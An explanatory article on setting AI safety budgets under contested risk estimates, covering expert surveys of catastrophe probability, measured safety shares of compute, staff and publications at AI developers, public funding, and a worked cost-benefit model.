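# How much of AI development spending should go to safety when the risks are contested

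## The budgeting problem and what deep uncertainty means

Safety spending in artificial intelligence (AI) is money, staff time or computing power used to reduce the chance or size of harm from AI systems. It covers work such as testing models before release, monitoring them in use and studying how they arrive at their outputs. People disagree about what counts, since much of the research that makes a model more dependable also makes it more useful, so a spending figure means little without a statement of what it includes. The harms range from fraud and accidents to catastrophes that could kill millions of people, or everyone. Informed people's estimates of the chance of the worst outcomes differ by a factor of a hundred or more, yet organisations still have to set a budget each year. An organisation that waits for experts to agree is in effect choosing to keep its current level of spending.

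### Who sets the budget, and as a share of what

A developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic divides its staff and its compute (the computing power used to train, test and run AI models) between safety work and capability research, which makes AI systems able to do more. A government can spend public money on safety or require developers to spend their own. Economists also ask how much society as a whole should spend, imagining it as a budget-setter that pays all the costs and bears all the losses. Jones (2025) takes this approach in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* and expresses the answer as a share of gross domestic product (GDP).

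These budget-setters can hold the same beliefs about the danger and still choose different amounts. A catastrophe would mostly harm people who neither own nor work for the company that caused it, and a company that weighs only its own losses has little reason to consider the harm to them. Jones considers the resulting level of spending almost certainly inefficient unless someone intervenes.

A safety share is safety spending divided by a total, and the choice of total matters as much as who sets the budget. The same effort can look generous or negligible depending on the total used. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from AI Futures Project in August 2026, includes an option under which the US government would require leading developers to use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research, most of it published. That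 leaves at most 5 percent for capability research. At those minimums, safety research would get 25 percent of all compute but five sixths of the compute left for research. If the rule had instead required a quarter of research compute for safety, with customers still taking 70 percent, safety would have received 7.5 percent of all compute.

Shares of GDP are on a different scale. Jones uses a figure of about $85,000 per person for American GDP, which makes 1 percent roughly $290 billion a year for the whole country. A share of GDP that sounds small can therefore exceed an industry's entire research budget.

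### Known risk, Knightian uncertainty and deep uncertainty

An insurer that covers house fires works with known risk. Decades of claims show how often houses of a given type burn, and two competent actuaries with the same records will estimate nearly the same probability of a fire.

The economist Frank Knight distinguished cases like this from those with no such basis. *The use of multiple models within an organisation* (2020) describes Knight's three classes: probabilities that follow from physical facts, as with a fair die, probabilities that follow from statistics, and mere estimates. Knightian uncertainty means having only an estimate to go on. An example is a bet on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn that holds red and black balls in an unknown proportion. The bettor knows how the draw works and what each colour pays, but not the odds.

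Deep uncertainty exists when the parties to a decision cannot agree on the probabilities, the model that produces them, or how to value the outcomes. The definition goes back to work at RAND, an American research organisation, particularly *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* by Lempert, Popper and Bankes. In RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, the term also covers cases where experts or stakeholders do not know these things, and disagreement on any one of the three is enough.

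Climate policy is the standard example. To work out how fast to cut emissions, economists use integrated assessment models, which join a model of the climate to a model of the economy. These models differ in structure, and there are no past cases to show which structure is right. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) describes the option of giving every model equal probability and averaging the results, but instead looks for policies that perform acceptably across the models without assigning them probabilities. The paper also notes that some literatures use "Knightian uncertainty" and "deep uncertainty" for the same thing. The narrower usage is more helpful for budgeting, because a person betting on the urn lacks one number, while a climate negotiator may face people who disagree about what that number would measure.

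None of this shows that probabilities are useless where there are no records. *The use of multiple models within an organisation* warns against citing Knight as an authority for that view, and argues that people's reasons for rejecting probabilities are often unsound. Someone who declines to name a probability but still approves a budget has, in effect, acted as though the probability lay within some range.

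AI catastrophe meets all three parts of the definition. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, illustrates the dispute about the model. The experts' views fell into two camps, one that regards advanced AI as a controllable tool and another that regards it as an uncontrollable agent. Many of the respondents were highly skilled in machine learning but had little exposure to the core concepts of AI safety, so some of the disagreement may reflect unequal familiarity with the arguments. But the two camps are also using different models of the risk, rather than different estimates within the same model.

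On values, some people use "doom" to mean human extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or a permanent loss of human control. They also disagree about how much weight to give people not yet born. In Jones's model, giving future generations even modest weight triples the value at stake. Probabilities are the most visible part of the dispute and have the most data.

### What researchers and forecasters estimate

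Most discussions start from a survey by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In autumn 2023 they questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, and asked random subsets of them one of three versions of a question about extinction. The median answer was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the version. The means were higher, at 14 to 19 percent, because a minority gave very high figures.

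The answers are less reliable than the sample size suggests. One version of the question asked about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment caused by "future AI advances", and another asked about the same outcome caused by human inability to control advanced AI. Loss of control is one way AI advances could cause extinction, so it can hardly be more probable, yet its median estimate was twice as high. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was asked. Those who first saw the odds of other rare events gave much lower estimates. Only 15 percent of the researchers contacted took part in the survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also reports the objection that the framing of the extinction questions promotes the idea of an existential threat.

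Survey results also depend on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports responses to a nearly identical question from the audience at a Harvard event on the subject. The median answer before the event was between 40 and 60 percent. People who choose to attend such an event are an unusual group, and so, to a lesser degree, are people who choose to answer a long survey about the future of AI.

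Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, provide another body of evidence. Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a 2022 tournament that brought them together with specialists in various global risks. The superforecasters gave much lower estimates of AI risk than the AI experts did, according to Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?*. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a later exercise with 22 people from opposite ends of the debate. Its latest figures, from May and June 2026, appear in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), for which it asked a standing panel about two scenarios. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant by 2030; in the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and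 physical tasks.

| Who answered | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | Extinction or severe disempowerment from AI advances | No limit | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Same survey, other respondents | The same, from inability to control AI | No limit | Median 10%, mean 19.4% |
| Same survey, other respondents | The same, from AI advances | 100 years | Median 5%, mean 14.4% |
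| Superforecasters, 2022 (Digital Watch) | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 (Digital Watch) | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | 3% |
| Sceptics, mainly superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute) | Existential catastrophe caused by AI | By 2100 | 0.12% |
| Concerned experts (Forecasting Research Institute) | Existential catastrophe caused by AI | By 2100 | 20% |
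| AI experts, 2026, slow progress (Forecasting Research Institute) | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people | By 2030; by 2100 | Median 0.08%; 2% |
| AI experts, 2026, rapid progress (Forecasting Research Institute) | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people | By 2030; by 2100 | Median 1%; 10% |

The gap between the sceptics and the concerned experts is more than 160-fold. The 2026 figures show, as the older surveys could not, that a good part of this spread depends on how fast AI advances. The same panel's estimate of the risk by 2030 goes from 0.08 to 1 percent when the assumption about progress changes. Opinion on progress has also shifted. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that between summer 2025 and spring 2026 both groups raised their expectations of AI's impact on society by 2040, the superforecasters by more.

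Risk estimates also depend on how bad an event must be to count. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a three-round study of 272 experts, conducted in late 2025. On present trends, the experts gave 18 of 24 types of AI risk a more than 10 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. The examples of a catastrophic outcome were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, which helps explain why these estimates look far more alarming than anything in the table. Governments value small reductions in the risk of death using the value of a statistical life, a fixed sum per death averted that is about $10 million in the United States. At that rate, a million deaths come to $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold.

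When the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage was by 2050, the median expert answered 62 percent and the median superforecaster 70 percent. The superforecasters were, if anything, more worried than the experts about harm of this size. A probability used to set a budget therefore has to be stated with the size of the loss it refers to.

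Individual estimates vary even more widely. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) lists views ranging from safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99 percent chance of doom to AI pioneer Yann LeCun's view that doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) cites a reported estimate from an OpenAI researcher of 70 percent within three years, assuming neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown. In September 2026, the head of alignment science at Anthropic put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) argues that such numbers seem authoritative because they look like statistics, but have no data behind them. Geoffrey Hinton, whose own estimate is 10 to 20 percent, similarly told CNN that such estimates are "a wild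 guess".

The objection is fair about the precision of the numbers, but it doesn't support a figure of zero, which would also be a guess. Although the researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues gave widely varying probabilities, 70 percent of them thought society should give AI safety research more priority than it had. Respondents could choose between "more" and "much more", but the question did not ask for an amount of money or a share of any budget.

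### The four quantities behind a budget

Even a perfect estimate of the probability would not fix a budget, which depends on four quantities:

- **Probability**: the chance of catastrophe over a stated period if nobody spends anything on safety.
- **Loss**: what the catastrophe would cost, including a value for the deaths.
- **Preventable fraction**: the part of the risk that safety spending could remove if it were unlimited.
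- **Effectiveness of spending**: how fast the risk falls as safety spending rises.

The last two receive much less public attention than the first, but they can reverse the conclusion it seems to support. Someone who thinks catastrophe is very likely, and also that no amount of research would help, has a reason to oppose building the technology but no reason to fund safety work on it. Large safety budgets make sense somewhere between two extremes. If a small sum removes nearly all the preventable risk, spending more adds little, and if even a huge sum removes almost none, the money is better spent elsewhere.

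There is little evidence on either quantity. Jones lets the preventable fraction range from zero to one, with one half as the baseline. Jones defines effectiveness as the share of preventable risk that spending a full year's GDP would remove, and again starts from one half. These values are assumptions made to see how the answer varies, not measurements. The expert study from late 2025 gives a rough hint that much of the risk is preventable, since the number of risks above the 10 percent mark fell from 18 to five with pragmatic mitigations in place. In an illustration from the AI Futures Project, strict risk limits on developers cut the chance of an AI takeover from 75 percent to around 40 percent, a reduction of a little under half. The AI Futures Project says it is highly uncertain, and the reduction comes from regulation that slows development, so it is little help in estimating how much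 risk a dollar of research would remove.

### The worked case

The following case is invented to compare budgeting methods on the same problem. Its round numbers are not estimates of the real risk.

| Item | Value |
|---|---|
| Cost of AI development | 200 billion dollars a year for ten years |
| Loss in a catastrophe | 20 trillion dollars |
| Ten-year chance without safety spending (p) | 0.1%, 1% or 10%, depending on the group |
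| Preventable fraction | One half |
| Effectiveness constant (k) | 5 billion dollars a year |
| Discounting | None: a dollar counts the same in every year |

The safety share in this case is yearly safety spending divided by the 200 billion dollars of yearly development cost, and society as a whole sets the budget. A loss of 20 trillion dollars equals two million deaths valued at 10 million dollars each, with no other damage. That is a very large disaster but far short of extinction. At the same rate, the loss of the American population alone would be about 170 times as large.

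Three groups of experts agree on every entry in the table except the probability, for which the highest estimate is 100 times the lowest. Without safety spending, the expected loss over the decade (the probability multiplied by the loss) is $20 billion for the most optimistic group, $200 billion for the middle group and $2 trillion for the most pessimistic. The last figure equals the total cost of developing AI over the decade. This example is simpler than real deep uncertainty, in which the groups would also disagree about the model and the value of the outcomes.

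With yearly safety spending of x, kept up for all ten years, the chance of catastrophe over the decade is

risk = p × (0.5 + 0.5 e^(−x/k))

where e is the mathematical constant 2.718. The form follows Jones's model. The first 0.5 is the half of the risk that no spending can touch. The second 0.5 is the preventable half, and the term after it shrinks that half as spending grows. With no spending the term equals one and the risk is simply p. Each further 5 billion dollars a year cuts whatever preventable risk remains by about 63 percent, so the first billions achieve the most and later ones have less left to remove.

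For the middle group, p is 1 percent. If spending is 5 billion dollars a year, a safety share of 2.5 percent of development cost, then x/k is 1 and e^(−1) is about 0.37. Half of that is 0.18, and adding the 0.5 that spending cannot reduce gives 0.68. The risk falls from 1 percent to about 0.68 percent, and no budget would bring it below 0.5 percent.

The least certain entry is k. With k at 5 billion dollars, spending about 3.5 billion a year, or 35 billion over the decade, removes half of the preventable risk. In Jones's baseline, removing half takes a full year of American GDP, around 29 trillion dollars. Safety spending is therefore about 800 times as effective in the worked case as in Jones's baseline, and no experiment has yet shown which assumption is closer to the truth.

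## What AI companies and governments spend on safety now

The worked case starts from a budget of zero, but real developers already spend something on safety, and anyone deciding whether to add more needs to know how much. Company accounts rarely list safety spending separately, so the available figures are estimates. They differ mainly because people have counted different things.

### How to count

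Suppose a developer spends $10 billion a year in total, including chips and salaries. It spends $200 million of this on research into controlling its models and on testing them for dangerous abilities, which almost everyone would call safety spending. The company also does three things that only some people would count as safety spending.

| Activity | Yearly cost | Safety share if this row and all rows above it count |
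|---|---|---|
| Control research and testing for dangerous abilities | $200 million | 2% |
| Monitoring for misuse | $400 million | 6% |
| Training against harmful output | $600 million | 12% |
| Security | $800 million | 20% |

Companies monitor for misuse by running automatic checks, called classifiers, on customers' requests and the model's answers, for example to block instructions for making a weapon. This prevents harm, but its cost grows with the number of customers, so safety's share of spending could rise just because the product sold well. Training against harmful output teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. It also makes the model presentable enough to sell, so a company with no interest in safety would still do much of it. Security stops thieves from copying the model's weights, the learned numbers it runs on. This protects the public, because a thief could remove the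 model's safeguards, but it also protects the company's most valuable property.

People judging a company's good faith will tend to leave out of its safety spending anything it would have paid for anyway. That makes less sense for someone estimating risk, because a safety measure works equally well whatever the company's reason for funding it.

In the worked case, the result depends heavily on how safety spending is defined. If the whole industry divided its $200 billion a year as this company does, it would spend $4 billion, $12 billion or $40 billion a year on safety, at shares of 2, 6 and 20 percent. For the middle group of experts, the risk formula then gives a remaining chance of catastrophe of about 0.72, 0.55 or 0.50 percent. About 45 percent of the preventable risk is left under the narrowest definition and nearly none under the broadest, even though the industry is doing exactly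 the same things in each calculation. The mistake is to keep the effectiveness constant at $5 billion a year while changing what counts as safety spending. That constant describes control research, so it is a poor guide to the effect of a budget that goes mostly to security and refusal training.

Work that makes a model both safer and more capable is harder to classify. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would count compute as capability research if it improves capabilities at all, even when it also improves safety. They want to verify that developers have slowed down, and a broad definition of safety would create a loophole. They admit many edge cases, but consider the exact line unimportant as long as no company can hide large capability gains in work classified as safety. However, their rule underestimates safety effort, since a project that helps safety and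 capability equally adds nothing to the safety total.

Dean and Larsen also give an invented example of what a company might disclose. The company uses 64 percent of its compute for capability research, 4 percent for other research and 4 percent for safeguard classifiers, while the rest serves customers or sits idle. If all the other research is safety work, safety gets 4 percent of all compute, or about 6 percent of research compute. Counting the classifiers as safety raises its share to 8 percent of all compute.

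### Compute

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published the most direct figure from any leading developer. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, posted on 17 September 2026, the company reported that it now tracks how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it allocates compute. The post appeared days after the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on leading developers to slow down together. Anthropic included compute partly because outsiders can verify it more easily than most other research inputs, according to *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026).

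Anthropic found that about 6 percent of the compute it used for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July 2026 went to safety research, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). When Anthropic counted only research and development done by AI, the safety share was about 12 percent. The two percentages have different denominators, so the higher one does not mean that Anthropic did twice as much safety work.

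Anthropic describes these figures as conservative. They exclude work that advances both safety and capability, as well as a separate pool of compute that runs its safety classifiers. IT之家 reports that the company also cautions that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so the share of compute does not directly measure overall effort.

The figure covers only one week, so it is thin evidence even for Anthropic. Developers train large models in bursts, and a single training run can use most of a week's compute. If research compute had been 50 percent higher the following week, with safety work unchanged, the share would have dropped from 6 to 4 percent. A round of safety tests before a release would have raised it. Anthropic also did the sorting itself, and calls the method a prototype. It plans to give outside evaluators access to its systems and data to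 monitor such figures. An audited series covering a year would be far more informative than one week.

One company's spending also doesn't show what the industry as a whole spends. Anthropic presents itself as unusually committed to safety, so its share of spending on safety may be higher than its competitors'. But a competitor that counted mixed-purpose work or classifiers as safety spending could report a higher share while doing less safety work.

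Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration statement it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public, provides more evidence on its compute spending. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that compute cost the company $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, with most of that going to research and development and less than a third to serving customers. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, puts the second-quarter bill at $5.6 billion, against revenue of $11.6 billion. The first-quarter bill must therefore have been about $3.3 billion. Total compute spending thus grew by about 70 percent in three months, so a safety team whose compute grew by 50 percent over the same period would have ended up with a smaller share.

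The filing and the July figure together give a rough dollar estimate. If research and development took two thirds of the $8.9 billion, it cost about $5.9 billion. Six percent of that is around $360 million for the half-year, or 4 percent of all Anthropic's compute spending. This assumes that the July week was typical and that an hour of compute cost the same whoever used it.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI do not appear to have published anything comparable. OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20 percent of its compute concerned future spending and does not show how much it used. Outsiders have made some progress in estimating total compute, which is needed to calculate the share spent on safety. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, estimates how much compute each leading developer uses for research and for running its models. It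 puts OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 at the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, with a 90 percent range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. Epoch AI based this estimate mainly on OpenAI's disclosed electrical power, and a second calculation from OpenAI's cloud bills gave nearly the same result.

Even the total depends on which compute is counted. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory receive compute from parent companies that also use AI to choose advertisements, and Epoch AI does not fully resolve which part supports frontier AI. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models also run on cloud companies' own services, and including or excluding that compute could change the estimates for those two developers by about 10 to 25 percent. That difference is small compared with the tenfold range in the invented company's safety share, so better estimates of total compute would not narrow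 the range much without agreement on what counts as safety.

### Money

A figure in money can include costs that compute leaves out, such as salaries and grants to outside researchers. But companies sort their costs by what they buy, not by what the purchase is for. Epoch AI has broken down the spending of MiniMax, Z.ai and Anthropic, three developers for which it could find enough data. MiniMax and Z.ai are Chinese companies that went public in January 2026 and had to publish detailed accounts. The figures for Anthropic come from press reports, and Epoch AI calls them somewhat speculative.

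| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total expenses | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |
| Compute for research and development | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Compute for running models | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, including other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other | Included above | 27% | 15% |

Safety spending could be in any of these rows. A safety researcher's experiments belong under research compute and the researcher's salary under staff, while classifiers that screen customers' requests would probably come under the cost of running models. An outsider cannot separate these amounts from the rest, but can use the breakdown to convert a share of research compute into a share of all spending. At Z.ai, research compute makes up 59 percent of expenses, so spending 6 percent of it on safety would come to about 3.5 percent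 of all spending, excluding salaries. At Anthropic, the same share would be about 2.5 percent.

Spending also measures cost, not the amount of work done. If the price of compute halves, a team can run the same experiments for half as much, and its safety spending falls without any loss of safety. A company that raises its safety researchers' pay to stop competitors from hiring them will report higher safety spending for the same research.

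### Staff

People are easier to count, because many of them describe their jobs in public. In a March Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) roughly estimated the number of safety staff at the leading developers and concluded that investment in safety roles looked like "a rounding error" beside the money going into more powerful systems. According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of the column, Olson found roughly 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3.4 percent of their combined workforce of more than 11,000.

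OpenAI accounts for around 200 of the 373 safety staff and xAI for two or three, which leaves about 170 at Anthropic and Google DeepMind together. Mentat objects that the count does not define safety work, so it combines teams at different companies that may do quite different things. A count of full-time staff also misses engineers who spend one day a week on safety. The total of 11,000 employees includes salespeople, lawyers and recruiters, which lowers the safety share. If half of the employees did technical work, and all the safety staff were technical, the safety share of technical staff would be nearly 7 percent.

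Combining the staff and compute figures gives a very rough estimate for Anthropic. If the company spent 6 percent of its 2025 research compute on safety, and 3.4 percent of the $2.9 billion that went on staff and other costs, its safety spending was about $350 million, or between 3 and 4 percent of its expenses. The inputs come from different years, and the staff share is an average over four companies, so the true figure could easily be half or double that. It would also be higher if security, refusal training and monitoring counted as safety spending.

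Headcounts can show a trend if the person counting uses the same definition every year. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* fits growth curves to the field of technical AI safety and finds that organisations grew in number by 24 percent a year and full-time staff by 21 percent. At that rate the workforce doubles in a little under four years. Anthropic's spending on cloud compute rose much faster, from $2.5 billion in 2024 to $6.8 billion in 2025, according to the press figures that Epoch AI used. A ratio of safety researchers to compute spending would therefore have fallen sharply, even though the field was growing quickly. Whether that matters depends on whether safety work needs to grow with the number of chips or with something else, such as the number of new models that need testing.

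### Publications

Anyone can check a count of published research. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke (2026) analysed on 8 January 2026 a set of 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index. Finke used a Google language model to assign probabilities, based on each item's title, that it concerned safety, capabilities or something else. Finke then used a statistical model to estimate how the share of each company's research that concerned safety had changed over time.

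The share at Anthropic fell steadily, while OpenAI's rose and Google DeepMind's rose slightly. Finke had not expected this, given Anthropic's reputation, and suggested that the company's safety research might have continued while its product teams published more. The uncertainty ranges for the three companies overlapped or nearly did. The method also counts a short blog post the same as a year-long project, and a title does not always show the research's purpose.

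Commenters on a second posting of the analysis raised more serious problems. Anthropic publishes many of its safety posts on a separate site that Finke's program apparently did not search, which could explain part of the company's decline. Google DeepMind also publishes a great deal of scientific research unrelated to its main language models, which lowers its apparent safety share. One commenter argued that public data could not answer Finke's question at all, because leading developers rarely publish the research that makes their best models more capable.

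Selective publication can make safety's share of a company's papers much larger than its share of the company's research. If a company has 100 research projects, six of them on safety, and publishes all six but only one in ten of the others, about 40 percent of its roughly 15 papers will be about safety. If it later becomes more secretive about capabilities, that percentage will rise even if its research doesn't change. Publication counts are therefore better evidence of what a company is willing to share than of how it divides its budget.

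### What the AI Safety Index measures

Finke recommended the Future of Life Institute's regular assessment of AI companies as a much better version of the same exercise. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology. The summer edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, but none of the domains is spending.

| Company | Overall grade | Score (out of 4.3) | Existential safety |
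|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

Readers can use the grades to compare companies' visible practices and track changes over time. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports the institute's finding that the largest companies had weakened key safety commitments. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

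These grades don't show what share of its spending a company devotes to safety. Anthropic's score is about twice Meta's, but that doesn't mean it spends twice as much on safety, either in dollars or as a share of its budget. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, so a company that did good safety work in private would lose marks. A company could also spend very little on writing an excellent safety framework, a document setting out what it will do if its models become dangerous. No company scored above a D+ for existential safety, which suggests that the assessors thought every company's preparations for the most severe risks were inadequate. The grades don't show whether more money would fix that, or how much would be needed.

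### Public bodies and foundations

Governments announce their budgets, so their spending is easier to find than companies'. The UK AI Security Institute tests advanced models and funds research. The US Department of Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute, tests models and develops standards. The EU AI Office enforces the EU's AI law for general-purpose models and promotes the use of AI. Canada has a smaller safety institute.

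Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, has long been the largest private funder of AI safety research outside the companies. The AI Safety Fund pools money from several leading developers and foundations. The amounts below come from the organisations' or governments' own announcements. They are sums for founding an organisation or for a particular programme, so they indicate scale rather than 2026 budgets.

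| Body or funder | Amount | What it was for | Announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £100 million | Initial funding for the taskforce that became the institute | 2023 |
| UK AI Security Institute and partners | Over £15 million | Grants for research on controlling AI systems | 2025 |
| US AI Safety Institute | Up to $10 million | One financial year | 2024 |
| EU AI Office | €46.5 million | Setting up the office | 2024 |
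| Canadian AI Safety Institute | 50 million Canadian dollars | Five years | 2024 |
| Open Philanthropy | About $40 million | Technical safety grants from one call for proposals | 2025 |
| AI Safety Fund | Over $10 million | Initial funding for research grants | 2023 |

These figures can also overstate or understate spending on safety. The EU AI Office spends money on enforcing the law and helping businesses adopt AI, as well as on severe risks. A public institute may use a government supercomputer or borrow staff from another department without either appearing in its budget. A grant can be counted twice, once when a foundation pays it and again when a university spends it.

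These public budgets are nonetheless small compared with Anthropic's compute costs, which were about $60 million a day in the second quarter of 2026, on Forlini's figures. The American institute's allocation for a year would have covered about four hours of that spending, and the British taskforce's initial funding would have covered about two days. Anthropic's safety compute for six months, estimated above at about $360 million, is larger than any sum in the table. If that estimate is even roughly right, a total that covers only public bodies and foundations will miss much of the world's safety spending.

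### The ratios of hundreds or thousands to one

People who argue for more safety spending often say that the world spends hundreds or thousands of times as much on making AI powerful as on making it safe. One source for such claims is an estimate by 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, that about $50 million went towards reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020, while companies spent billions on making it more capable. The ratio depends on how many billions companies spent. It would be 100 to 1 if they spent $5 billion and 1,000 to 1 if they spent $50 billion.

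A widely repeated comparison of researcher numbers comes from a 2023 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked at OpenAI. He compared perhaps 100,000 machine learning researchers overall with about 300 working on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The ratio is more than 300 to 1. The comparison covers the whole world, including academics whose work has little to do with the most advanced models, and uses a narrow definition of safety.

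Figures from inside the leading companies give much lower ratios. Anthropic's 6 percent means about 16 units of other research compute for each unit of safety research, and its 12 percent means about seven. Olson's staff count gives about 28 other employees for each person working on safety. But comparing the same 373 people with Aschenbrenner's 100,000 researchers brings the ratio back up to nearly 270 to 1. Most of the difference between 28 and 270 therefore comes from the choice of denominator and is not evidence of how seriously the companies take safety.

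Anthropic's own accounts can produce an even more dramatic ratio, but it is meaningless. Forlini puts Anthropic's commitments for compute and infrastructure in the coming years at $542 billion to $567 billion. Doubling the half-year estimate of $360 million gives about $720 million a year for safety compute, so the ratio is more than 750 to 1. Both figures have respectable sources, but the ratio compares one year of safety spending with commitments that stretch over as many as 20 years, some of which will pay for compute that safety researchers use.

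In 2020, when the field was tiny and mostly outside the companies, a ratio of hundreds to one may well have been accurate for work aimed specifically at preventing catastrophe. It could still be accurate today for some narrow kinds of research. But the little direct evidence on how leading developers now divide their research points to a much lower ratio, somewhere between seven and 30 to one at the companies that have been counted.

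### What an observed share can tell a budget-setter

If every developer published an audited safety share, and it came to 6 percent of research compute across the industry, that figure would describe what companies do without establishing what they should do. The philosopher David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that a conclusion about what ought to be does not follow from statements about what is, unless one adds a premise about what matters. Describing the figure as "only 6 percent" or "a full 6 percent" suggests criticism or praise without supplying that premise.

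Even if AI companies know their own technology best, their safety spending is some evidence of what they think is useful to themselves but little evidence of what would suit society as a whole, which would bear most of the loss. Matching the industry average has the same weakness, because the average includes every company's mistakes.

A high ratio of capability to safety spending doesn't prove that safety is neglected. Airlines spend far more on fuel than on inspecting their aircraft, but this doesn't mean they should spend the same on both. To judge whether the share spent on safety is too low, whoever sets the budget has to estimate the value of the losses that another dollar of safety spending would prevent, and check whether it exceeds a dollar.

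## Calculating a budget from the value of lives and losses

Cost-benefit analysis, which governments use to judge safety rules, can also be used to set the whole safety budget. Under this approach, spending should rise until the last dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss. Below that level, another dollar would prevent more than a dollar of expected loss, and above it, less. Economists call this a marginal rule because it depends on what the next dollar achieves, not the average effect of all the dollars before it.

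In the worked case, the average and marginal returns on safety spending differ greatly. If the most pessimistic group of experts is right, spending $100 billion a year would roughly pay for itself over the decade, because the first few billion dollars would prevent so much loss. But nearly all the spending beyond the first $15 billion a year would prevent less loss than it cost.

### The best budget in the worked case

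Society spends x dollars a year on safety for ten years, or 10x in all. It also faces an expected loss, which is the remaining chance of catastrophe multiplied by the loss L of $20 trillion. The best budget makes the sum of the two as small as possible:

total cost = 10x + pL × (0.5 + 0.5 e^(−x/k))

Raising x by one dollar a year costs ten dollars over the decade. It lowers the expected loss by (0.5 pL / k) × e^(−x/k). At the best budget these two amounts are equal, and solving for x gives

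x = k ln(0.5 pL / 10k)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The fraction inside the brackets is the loss that the very first dollar prevents. If that is less than a dollar, the logarithm is negative and the best budget is zero, since nobody can spend a negative amount.

For the middle group, the preventable half of the expected loss is 0.5 × 1% × $20 trillion, or $100 billion. Dividing that by ten times k, or $50 billion, gives 2, so the first dollar prevents two dollars of loss. The natural logarithm of 2 is about 0.69, and multiplying it by k, which is $5 billion, gives a budget of about $3.5 billion a year.

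| Group | Chance without safety spending | Loss prevented by the first dollar | Best yearly budget | Share of development cost | Remaining chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 0.1% | $0.20 | 0 | 0% | 0.1% |
| Middle | 1% | $2 | $3.5 billion | 1.7% | 0.75% |
| Pessimistic | 10% | $20 | $15 billion | 7.5% | 5.25% |

The pessimistic group's probability is ten times the middle group's, but its budget is only a little over four times as large, because returns diminish as spending rises. The optimistic group's probability is a tenth of the middle group's, which is too low to justify any spending. The marginal rule gives each group its own budget but doesn't show how to combine their probabilities.

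These budgets include current spending. An industry that already spent $4 billion a year on control research and testing, the narrowest definition used earlier, would be spending slightly more than the middle group's budget and far less than the pessimistic group's.

### Why weaker effectiveness can raise the budget or remove it

Suppose safety spending is ten times less effective, so that k is $50 billion a year. For the middle group, the first dollar spent then prevents only 20 cents of loss, so the best budget drops to zero. For the pessimistic group, the first dollar still prevents two dollars of loss, and the best budget more than doubles, to about $35 billion a year.

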